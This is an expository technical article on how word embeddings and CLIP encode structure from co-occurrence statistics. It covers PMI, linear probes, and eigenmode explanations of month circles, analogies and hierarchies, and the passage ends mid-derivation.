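# Gaps between learned representations and data structure in word embeddings and vision-language models

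## Embeddings, co-occurrence and linear probes

An embedding is a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, that a trained model assigns to a word, a text or an image. The model learns these numbers during training. Items that appear in similar circumstances receive vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can estimate how similar two items are in meaning by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Embeddings also contain finer patterns. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, both in simple word embeddings and inside large language models.

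Such patterns come from regularities in the training data, but they match those regularities only partly. Some regularities are not encoded in the vectors at all, and others are encoded in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, may also encode information in its vectors that it does not use when comparing a picture with a sentence. These problems all look like the same mistake in the model's behavior, but they have different causes and remedies.

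### Learning from nearby words

A static word embedding gives each word one vector, whatever the context, so "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". The two best-known methods for making these embeddings are word2vec and GloVe.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out the most familiar form of word2vec, the skip-gram model. Training moves through a large body of text, the corpus, one word at a time. At each position the model tries to predict the words a few places to either side. Every word *w* has two vectors, $v_w$ for when it stands at the centre and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour, and the predicted probability of finding neighbour *o* near centre word *c* is

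$$p(o\mid c)=\frac{\exp(v'_o\cdot v_c)}{\sum_{w}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_c)}$$

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so it can have millions of terms for each prediction. Mikolov and colleagues therefore used a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour, the program draws between two and twenty random words, depending on the size of the corpus, and training adjusts the vectors so that the real neighbour scores high and the random words score low. If two words have the same neighbours, training pushes their vectors in the same directions, and they end up close together.

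Surprisingly, differences between vectors also carried meaning. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a vector whose nearest word is Paris, although the model was never trained to identify capitals. This method is less reliable than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one standard test but under 30% in a larger one.

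GloVe starts from counts instead of predictions. One pass through the corpus fills a table whose entry $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word *j* appears near word *i*. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that meaning shows up in ratios of these numbers. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it was close to 1. To get ratios out of differences between vectors, one needs logarithms, and so GloVe fits its vectors to satisfy

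$$w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j\approx\log X_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ are the word and neighbour vectors and the *b* terms absorb how common each word is. The fit gives less weight to rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, and skips pairs that never occur.

### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other in text. For image data the term covers two concepts that appear in the same caption or the same image. Raw counts are a poor guide to association, since "the" co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by asking how much more often two words co-occur than they would if they were independent. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought it into the study of word association in 1990:

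$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If two words each have probability 0.01 and are independent, they co-occur with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If they instead co-occur with probability 0.0004, four times the chance rate, their PMI is log 4, which is about 1.39 with natural logarithms or exactly 2 in base 2. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words co-occur less often than chance.

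Church and Hanks calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) with base-2 logarithms on 44 million words of news copy. "Set" followed by "off" scored 6.2, which means the pair occurred more than 64 times as often as chance predicts. "Set" followed by "about" scored −0.6. They trusted negative scores much less because two words that each occur ten times per million should occur together by chance only once in ten billion positions, and a corpus of this size cannot show that a pair is rarer than that. Scores also depend on the width of the window, since narrow windows pick out fixed phrases such as "bread and butter" and wide ones pick out shared topics. A language therefore has no single PMI table, because the values depend on the corpus and the way of counting.

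Karkada and others have shown mathematically that word2vec-type models learn, to a good approximation, the strongest patterns in a PMI table.

### Learning from images and captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that applies a related idea to images. CLIP has separate image and text encoders, which produce vectors of the same length in a shared space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them.

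CLIP compares an image with a text by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In training, the program takes a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Only *N* of these *N*² pairings are real. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down, is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image:

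$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a learned temperature that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes mismatched pairs with high similarity from those with low similarity. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

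An early version of CLIP was trained to predict the words of each caption from its image. Switching to the easier task of picking out the right caption made learning about four times as efficient, measured by how quickly the model learned to recognise objects in a standard test. But once an image's own caption scores higher than the other 32,767 in the batch, the loss does little to align further detail between the two encoders, and a random batch will seldom contain a caption that differs from the right one only in which object is red.

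After training, CLIP can classify images without further examples. The user writes a caption for each candidate class, and CLIP selects the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This method uses the model's own comparison of image and text, and other methods applied to the same vectors can give different answers.

### Structure in the data and structure in the world

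"Structure in the data" means a regularity that someone could compute from the corpus alone, without knowing what the words refer to. Cycles are one kind. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they fall in the year. Analogies are another, since capitals relate to their countries' names in much the same way across thousands of sentences. Hierarchies, such as "dog" and "cat" falling under "animal", also affect how words are used, though Karkada and colleagues regard the resulting geometry in embeddings as still unexplained.

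Caption-level co-occurrence counts show how often "red" appears with "cube", but not which colour belongs to which object. "A red cube beside a blue sphere" and "a blue cube beside a red sphere" contain the same words, so they contribute the same counts. The word order in each caption specifies the pairing, but the counts omit word order.

Text does not capture all the structure in the world, because people do not write down everything that is true. Linguists call the resulting skew reporting bias. Bananas are yellow, for example, so people rarely write "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that, in large text corpora, writers mention a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Captions have similar gaps. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people who describe images tend to leave out where things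 are, how many there are and what happens before or after, unless told to include these details.

An embedding that places "banana" far from "yellow" may therefore accurately reflect biased text. In that case, the training method is not at fault, and more of the same data may not help. The corpus may still contain the fact even if local co-occurrences don't show it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. They found that very large models trained on text alone overcame some of the bias seen in smaller ones, so the text must have contained enough indirect evidence to recover the colours.

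### Linear probes and R²

To find out what information a set of vectors contains, researchers most often train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from the frozen embeddings. The probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) popularised the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network.

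When the property is a category, the usual score is accuracy. When it is a number, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

with $y_i$ the true values, $\hat y_i$ the predictions and $\bar y$ the mean. Take four cities at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and an embedding with a single entry that is 0 for the two southern cities and 1 for the two northern ones. The best linear probe predicts 15 for the southern pair and 35 for the northern pair. Each prediction is off by 5, so the squared errors add up to 100. Guessing the mean of 25 every time would give 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. R² is 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. That sounds high for a probe that cannot tell the two cities in either pair apart. A perfect probe scores 1, one no better than the mean scores 0,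 and on cities outside its training set a bad probe can score below 0.

A linear probe can also score low on a property that the embedding determines completely. Suppose an embedding entry is −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four words, and the property is the square of that entry, so its values are 4, 1, 1 and 4. The best straight line is flat and R² is 0, but a probe that can square its input scores 1.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a general definition. They measure how much a vector improves predictions made with a limited family of predictors. Their example is an encrypted message that contains the enemy's full plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. With no limit on the family, their measure equals ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals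 R² multiplied by the variance of the property.

Computation can therefore make information more usable without adding any. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, at successive depths, and the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. All the information about the image in the later layers was already in the pixels, but the later layers represented it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

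### Missing, not linearly readable, or unused

When an embedding model seems to lack some piece of structure, there are three possibilities.

The information may be missing from the vectors. If a program represents a caption by adding up its static word embeddings, the two captions about the cube and the sphere get the same vector, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

A model's representations may contain information that a linear probe can't recover. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A piece's colour follows from who owns it and whose turn it is, but combining those two facts takes more than a weighted sum.

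A model may also fail to use structure that a probe can read from its representations. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP performed close to chance when choosing between captions with swapped attributes, although linear probes could read the right pairings from its image and text vectors almost perfectly.

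That last result is possible because CLIP and the probe can read the image vector along different directions. CLIP's comparison is itself a linear readout, since its choice between two captions depends only on the dot product of the image vector with the difference between the caption vectors. A probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples, so it can use whichever direction works best, whereas CLIP is limited to the direction that the text encoder supplies, which may be the wrong one.

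Different tests pick out the different cases:

| Case | Linear probe | More flexible probe | CLIP's own comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | fails | fails | fails |
| Present, not linearly readable | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Readable but unused | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The comparison fails in every row, so a benchmark that measures only whether CLIP picks the right caption cannot distinguish the cases. The probe columns also need caution, because a flexible probe may fail if it had too few examples, or succeed by memorising its training labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses the memorisation risk at length. Proving that information is missing requires stronger evidence, such as two inputs that differ in the property but receive identical vectors.

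Information can also become readable later in a model, so a failed linear probe at one point is weak evidence that the information has been lost. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tracked the typical colours of objects shown in greyscale. Further training of a vision-language model sometimes made those colours harder to read from its image encoder, but they became readable again in later stages of the model. The most likely explanation is that training changed how the encoder represents the colours, though later stages can also supply a colour from what they have learned about the object.

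A successful probe also does not show that the model relies on the information the probe found. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, on different tasks, so the probe's success is only a correlation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing this directly by removing or altering the information inside the model and checking whether its output changes as predicted.

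## How word embeddings turn co-occurrence counts into geometry

To judge whether an embedding has lost some structure, we need to know what it would look like if it had lost none. For static word embeddings, theory now predicts this in fair detail. Training uses only which words occur near each other, so the geometry of the vectors must come from a table of co-occurrence counts. In several cases, researchers have derived the geometry mathematically from this table and then compared it with trained vectors.

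### The table that word2vec approximates

Under negative sampling, the model in effect estimates the probability that a pair of words came from the corpus rather than from a random draw. That estimate is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where *x* is the dot product of the two words' vectors.

Suppose a pair of words would occur together 100 times in a corpus by chance, but actually does so 400 times. If training draws five random words for every real neighbour, the pair appears 400 times as a real example and about 500 times as a random one. The best estimate of the probability that an example of this pair is real is therefore 400/900, and the dot product that yields this estimate is log(400/500), or about −0.22.

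In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, solved this problem for every pair at once. With *k* random words per real neighbour, the best dot product for word *w* and neighbour *c* is

$$v_w\cdot v'_c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

In the example, the PMI is log 4 and *k* is 5, so the best dot product is log 4 − log 5. If all the dot products reach their best values, multiplying the matrix of word vectors by the matrix of neighbour vectors gives the PMI table with every entry lowered by log *k*. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit factorisation, because word2vec splits the table into two thinner matrices without building it.

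This result holds only if the vectors are long enough for the dot products to vary independently, so that each can take its best value. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion entries, but their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers each. Vectors that short can only approximate the best values. The approximation favours frequent pairs, because an error on a pair that appears often in training adds more to the loss.

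They also measured how far trained vectors fell short of the optimum. Trained with one random word per real neighbour, word2vec missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. A much cruder representation, the PMI table with every negative entry set to zero, missed it by less than 0.0001%. Yet on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors scored 59% and the crude table 45%. So for analogies, which parts of the PMI table the vectors preserve matters more than how closely they reproduce the whole table, but the 2014 result does not establish which parts those are.

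### The strongest eigenmodes

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, settled it for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the loss with the first few terms of its Taylor series, gave each word a single vector for both of its roles, and weighted the pairs so that common words do not dominate. After these changes, training minimises the squared difference between the table of dot products $WW^\top$ and a fixed table $M^\star$:

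$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words *i* and *j* co-occur, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The numerator is the actual co-occurrence rate minus the rate expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two rates. The entry is 0 for independent words, as in the PMI table. It is 1.2 for a pair that co-occurs four times as often as expected by chance, compared with a PMI of 1.39.

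The PMI table and $M^\star$ differ at the negative end. A pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of minus infinity but an entry of only −2 in $M^\star$. A least-squares fit to the PMI table therefore uses much of its capacity on pairs that rarely co-occur. Karkada and colleagues tested both fits using 200-dimensional vectors for a 10,000-word vocabulary from Wikipedia. Fitting the PMI table gave 8.4% accuracy on a standard set of analogies, compared with 66.3% for fitting $M^\star$ and 68.0% for ordinary word2vec.

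To find the best fit, one splits $M^\star$ into eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern that assigns one number to each word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A vector of length *d* has room for *d* modes, and the squared error is smallest when these are the *d* strongest. The coordinates of word *i* are then

$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the value that mode *μ* gives to word *i*, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the mode's eigenvalue. (The bars matter only for negative eigenvalues, which come up at the end of this section.) Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the formula fixes the shape of the point cloud but not the individual numbers in a trained vector.

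Training also picks up the modes in order of strength. When the vectors start out very small and random, the time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the loss falls in steps as each mode is learned. In Wikipedia, the words closest to the first mode were personal names, those closest to the second concerned government, and those closest to the third concerned places. By the hundredth mode, the closest words had no obvious theme.

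The theory relies on simplifications that seem to make little difference. The simplified model scored 65.1% on the analogies, and its leading modes aligned closely with those of real word2vec. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe.

### A year with four seasons

A table small enough to solve by hand shows how eigenmodes become geometry. Take the words "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter", and let the entry of $M^\star$ be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

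$$M^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. It has four eigenmodes:

| Eigenvalue | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | What the mode looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant all year |
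| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | one cycle a year, spring against autumn |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | one cycle a year, summer against winter |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | two cycles a year, alternating |

As a check, multiplying the first row of the matrix by the alternating pattern gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is 0.3 times the pattern's value for spring.

The embedding is obtained by scaling each mode to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the two coordinates from the once-a-year modes, spring lies at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The seasons sit on a circle in calendar order, although the table does not explicitly describe a circle. The constant mode gives all four words the same coordinate, 0.69, and the alternating mode gives them 0.27 or −0.27.

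With all four coordinates, the vectors' dot products reproduce the table exactly. For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 0.4, the sum of 0.475 from the constant mode, 0 from the two once-a-year modes, and −0.075 from the alternating mode.

The modes are waves because the table is unchanged when each season is replaced by the next, spring by summer, summer by autumn and so on. The modes must therefore keep their form under the same shift, and the patterns that do so are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in the year.

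### Months, years and states

The 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues applies this argument to real text. Their theory treats the dependence of month co-occurrence on distance in the year as exact:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

This property is called translation symmetry. It implies that January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August. Since $M^\star$ depends only on the ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, it has the same symmetry, and the 12 × 12 table for the months is circulant. Its eigenmodes are again sines and cosines, and each eigenvalue is the strength of the corresponding frequency in the function *C*.

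In Wikipedia, association between months fades roughly exponentially with distance. That makes the slow waves strongest. Leaving out the constant mode and a common scale factor, the coordinates of month *m* are

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right),\qquad a_n\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+(\pi n\sigma)^2}}$$

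where σ sets how slowly association fades, on a scale where the year has length 2. The formula for $a_n$ becomes exact as the number of points round the year grows. A plot of the two strongest coordinates shows a circle. A third coordinate adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into the rim of a saddle.

To test this, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and built embeddings from the resulting $M^\star$. The months formed the predicted loop. They left "May" out when choosing the axes of the plot, because its vector also reflects the verb. The exponential curve fitted the table well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. This misfit doesn't affect the shape, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the modes unchanged. In the four-season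 table, for example, raising self-similarity from 1 to 1.5 would change the eigenvalues from 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to 2.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.8. When they treated whole dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves.

Historical years do not wrap around as months do. The year 1700 is not next to 2020, so the co-occurrence table is no longer circulant, although its entries still depend only on the gap between two years. The modes are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The strongest mode contrasts early years with late ones, and the next contrasts the middle of the period with both ends. Plotted against each other, these two modes trace an open arch with the years in order along it. Higher-frequency modes add ripples to the curve. A linear probe can read the date from the modes because together they can approximate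 a straight line.

The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted arch, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years involved have unusual co-occurrence counts, which break the assumed symmetry. The embedding still follows the actual counts, so the kinks reflect a failure of the assumption about the text rather than of the embedding.

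US states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so there is no simple formula for their eigenmodes. Karkada and colleagues instead computed the modes numerically for the 48 contiguous states, assuming that the association between two states fades exponentially with the distance between their centres. The strongest modes vary slowly across the map, so neighbouring states get similar values. The modes of the Wikipedia embeddings looked much the same. This test is looser than the one for months, because they chose the strength and range of the association by eye and judged the match by comparing coloured maps.

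Karkada and colleagues then looked for the same shapes in larger models from Google. Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, represents the months as a circle and the years as an open curve in its internal activations. The state maps appear both there and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. Some features of Gemma's activations are unrelated to co-occurrence. The model splits years into digits, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 are more similar than they should be, and its strongest mode for the states separates names by how many pieces the model splits them into. They dropped that mode before comparing the maps.

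The circle still appears at moderate dimension even when all co-occurrences between months are deleted from the table.

### Analogies from independent attributes

Months and years vary along a continuum, but many other differences between words are closer to binary, such as singular or plural, male or female. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of such binary attributes and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute.

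The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" vary in two attributes, royalty and gender. If agreeing on an attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1.5 and differing on it multiplies it by 0.5, then king and queen, which agree on royalty but differ on gender, co-occur at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the chance rate. King and man agree on gender but differ on royalty, so their rate is also 0.75 times chance. King and woman differ on both attributes and co-occur at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the chance rate.

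Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each PMI value becomes a royalty term plus a gender term, and the PMI table has only three eigenmodes with nonzero eigenvalues: a constant, one that separates royal words from common ones, and one that separates male words from female ones. Every vector is therefore the sum of a shared part, a royalty part, and a gender part. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only the difference in royalty, and subtracting "woman" from "queen" leaves the same vector, so king − man + woman = queen exactly. In general, *d* attributes give a PMI table of rank at most *d* + 1, and all analogies of this kind hold exactly, regardless of how strong the attributes are.

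A fourth pattern is possible for these words, positive for king and woman and negative for queen and man. It encodes an interaction between the two attributes, and a coordinate of that kind would spoil the analogy. Its eigenvalue depends on which table the embedding approximates:

| Table | Eigenvalue of each attribute mode | Eigenvalue of the interaction mode |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
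| PMI | 2.20 | 0 |
| $M^\star$ | 1.97 | 0.14 |

An embedding built from raw ratios can still solve analogies if it has too few dimensions to include the interaction modes, but it gets worse as dimensions are added. An embedding built from $M^\star$ keeps most of the benefit of taking the logarithm. As expected, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from logarithms of Wikipedia data beat vectors built from raw ratios on a benchmark of 19,544 analogies. In simulations, the analogies also held with random noise in every entry of the table, even when only 15% of the possible attribute combinations existed as words.

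Earlier papers had proved that analogies can be linear. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gave conditions that the counts must meet, including that the PMI of a pair plus the logarithm of its co-occurrence probability is the same for every pair in the relation. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived the linear relation from the PMI table with explicit error terms. The attribute model adds a reason why ordinary text might come close to meeting such conditions.

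In embeddings trained on real text, word pairs that share a relation have only approximately the same difference vector. When Karkada and colleagues collected the difference vectors for a single relation, such as verb forms like "went" and "going", the vectors looked like one shared direction plus random noise. Analogy scores were higher for relations whose shared direction stood out more clearly from the noise.

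### Hierarchies from coarse to fine

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the same approach to hierarchies. They use WordNet, a database that links nouns to the broader categories they belong to, and measure the distance between two words as the number of steps along its branches. In Wikipedia-style statistics, the average entry of $M^\star$ falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

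The symmetry here is a swap rather than a shift. Suppose a hierarchy of seven words has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". If association depends only on distance in the hierarchy, swapping the entire "plant" branch with the "animal" branch leaves the table unchanged, and so does swapping "bird" with "fish".

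Each eigenmode then either treats the two sides of a fork alike or gives them opposite signs. The strongest mode has the same sign for all seven words. The next is positive for plants and negative for animals, and the two after that are equally strong and separate flower from tree and bird from fish. With the decay that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, the eigenvalues of these four modes are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. Nava and Wyart prove that whenever association is positive and falls with distance, the leading mode for a larger branch is at least as strong as the leading mode for a smaller one, so broad distinctions enter an embedding before fine ones.

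For a wider test, they sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the leading modes of the word vectors with the predicted ones. The overlap was much higher than after shuffling the words, both for word2vec-type vectors and for the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. But it was not perfect, and they had excluded candidate words with several meanings, so the result describes a tendency across many trees more than the exact layout of any one tree.

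### Conditions for an exact match

The matrix of dot products between word vectors, called their Gram matrix, can equal $M^\star$ exactly only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as $M^\star$ has nonzero eigenvalues. For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, that can mean thousands of dimensions. Vectors with fewer dimensions lose the weakest modes.

$M^\star$ must also be positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. If each season's self-similarity were 0.6 instead of 1, every eigenvalue would drop by 0.4, and the last would become −0.1. No four vectors could have these dot products, because spring − summer + autumn − winter would need a squared length of −0.4.

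Real tables are far from meeting this condition. In the 10,000-word Wikipedia table of Karkada and colleagues, only 4,795 eigenvalues were zero or above. Word2vec can still fit a negative mode because it has separate word and neighbour vectors and can flip the mode's sign in one of the two sets. But when the word vectors are compared with each other, the mode appears as if its eigenvalue were positive, which is why the formula for *W* contains an absolute value. The practical effect was small for words for months and years, where the predictions of Karkada and colleagues usually missed the overall size of the curves but got their frequencies and relative proportions right.

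Even an exact match leaves out word order, because $M^\star$ contains only pair statistics. Language models also learn from longer contexts. Gemma 2 2B places the word "May" off the circle of months at every layer when it appears alone, but when it follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over successive layers.

Language models nonetheless show the same circles and trees, which suggests that pair statistics still shape much of their geometry, though a similar shape does not prove a shared cause. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, the word and context vectors factorise a table of which words ever follow which contexts, and training learns the strongest patterns first. In the paper's small artificial dataset about organisms, the strongest pattern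 separated plants from animals.

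## Where word embeddings depart from the corpus statistics

Word vectors depart from the corpus statistics in several ways. The best understood is that an embedding with too few dimensions loses weak eigenmodes. An embedding can also show a pattern that is absent from the counts for the words involved, and a word's frequency can affect its vector even when its associations stay the same.

### Losing the weakest modes

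The four-season table has eigenvalues of 1.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so an exact copy needs four dimensions. A three-dimensional embedding leaves out the 0.3 mode, whose sign alternates from one season to the next. This raises the similarity between neighbouring seasons from 0.4 to 0.475, lowers the similarity between opposite seasons from 0.1 to 0.025, and lowers each season's similarity with itself from 1 to 0.925. The seasons still lie on a circle in the right order, but neighbours are now 19 times as similar as opposites, instead of four times.

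Cutting the embedding to two dimensions loses more information. The two once-a-year modes are equally strong, so the best fit can keep either one or any blend of them. If it keeps the mode that contrasts spring with autumn, summer and winter both have the value 0 in that mode, so they get identical vectors and no probe can distinguish them.

Which patterns an embedding loses first depends largely on how many words share them. Suppose *n* words all have the same association *a* with one another and with themselves. Their shared pattern has an eigenvalue of *n* × *a*. Twelve words with an association of 0.5 give an eigenvalue of 6, while 2,000 words with an association of only 0.05 give 100. Leaving out a pattern adds the square of its eigenvalue to the total squared error, which is 36 for the first pattern and 10,000 for the second. The more widespread pattern therefore gets a dimension long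 before the other, even though its associations are weaker.

Every entry of $M^\star$, the normalised co-occurrence table that word2vec approximately factorises, lies between −2 and 2. A pattern that involves only *n* words therefore cannot have an eigenvalue above 2*n*. For a pattern that only contrasts "daisy" with "poppy", the limit is 4.

Broad splits in a hierarchy involve more words than fine ones, which fits the coarse-to-fine order that Nava and Wyart proved. That order does not depend on which distinctions are useful. A small embedding may score well on broad tests of similarity but fail in an application that depends on telling daisies from poppies.

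### Negative eigenvalues

Extra dimensions do not help embeddings match modes that have negative eigenvalues, because matching one exactly would require a vector with a negative squared length. About half the modes in the Wikipedia table have negative eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that the eigenvalues cluster around zero on both sides. A smaller number lie well outside this cluster, and these probably carry most of the meaning.

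Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, offer a mathematical reason for the even split. They treat the word vectors as independent random draws and assume that a single rotation or reflection turns every word vector into the matching neighbour vector. Because the PMI table is symmetric, applying this transformation twice must return each vector to its starting point, so it only flips the signs of some coordinates. The table also resembles a random symmetric matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the transformation must flip about half the coordinates. Real word vectors are not independent random draws, so the argument probably describes the many weak modes better than the strong ones.

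In comparisons between word vectors, a negative mode that word2vec has fitted by flipping signs appears with the wrong sign. An embedding can avoid this by omitting the mode. Both outcomes distort the season table with a self-similarity of 0.6, where the weakest eigenvalue is −0.1:

| Pair | Table | Mode omitted | Mode with wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season with itself | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
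| Neighbouring seasons | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| Opposite seasons | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

Nava and Wyart omit the negative modes from their word vectors. Every error is twice as large in the last column, which comes from word2vec's two sets of vectors.

### Recovering months from other words

Limiting the number of dimensions can also restore structure missing from the direct counts. Karkada and colleagues set every entry between two months to zero in their co-occurrence table for 25,000 Wikipedia words, as if months co-occurred only at the chance rate. They built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and their dot products closely matched the original entries instead of the zeros.

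The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". "December" and "January" therefore have similar associations with many other words, even after their association with each other is gone.

A small calculation shows how an embedding can restore associations that have been removed from a table of word statistics. In the original table, "December", "January" and ten winter words all have an association of 0.5 with one another and with themselves. The entries among the two months, including each month's entry with itself, are then set to zero. An exact copy of the altered table would give December and January a dot product of zero, but an embedding that keeps only the strongest mode gives 0.37, most of the way back to 0.5. With 100 winter words instead of ten, it gives 0.48.

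Karkada and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which the time of year affects every seasonal word. Each word *i* has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$$

The function *g* is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. At any given time of year, the words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the whole year then gives

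$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

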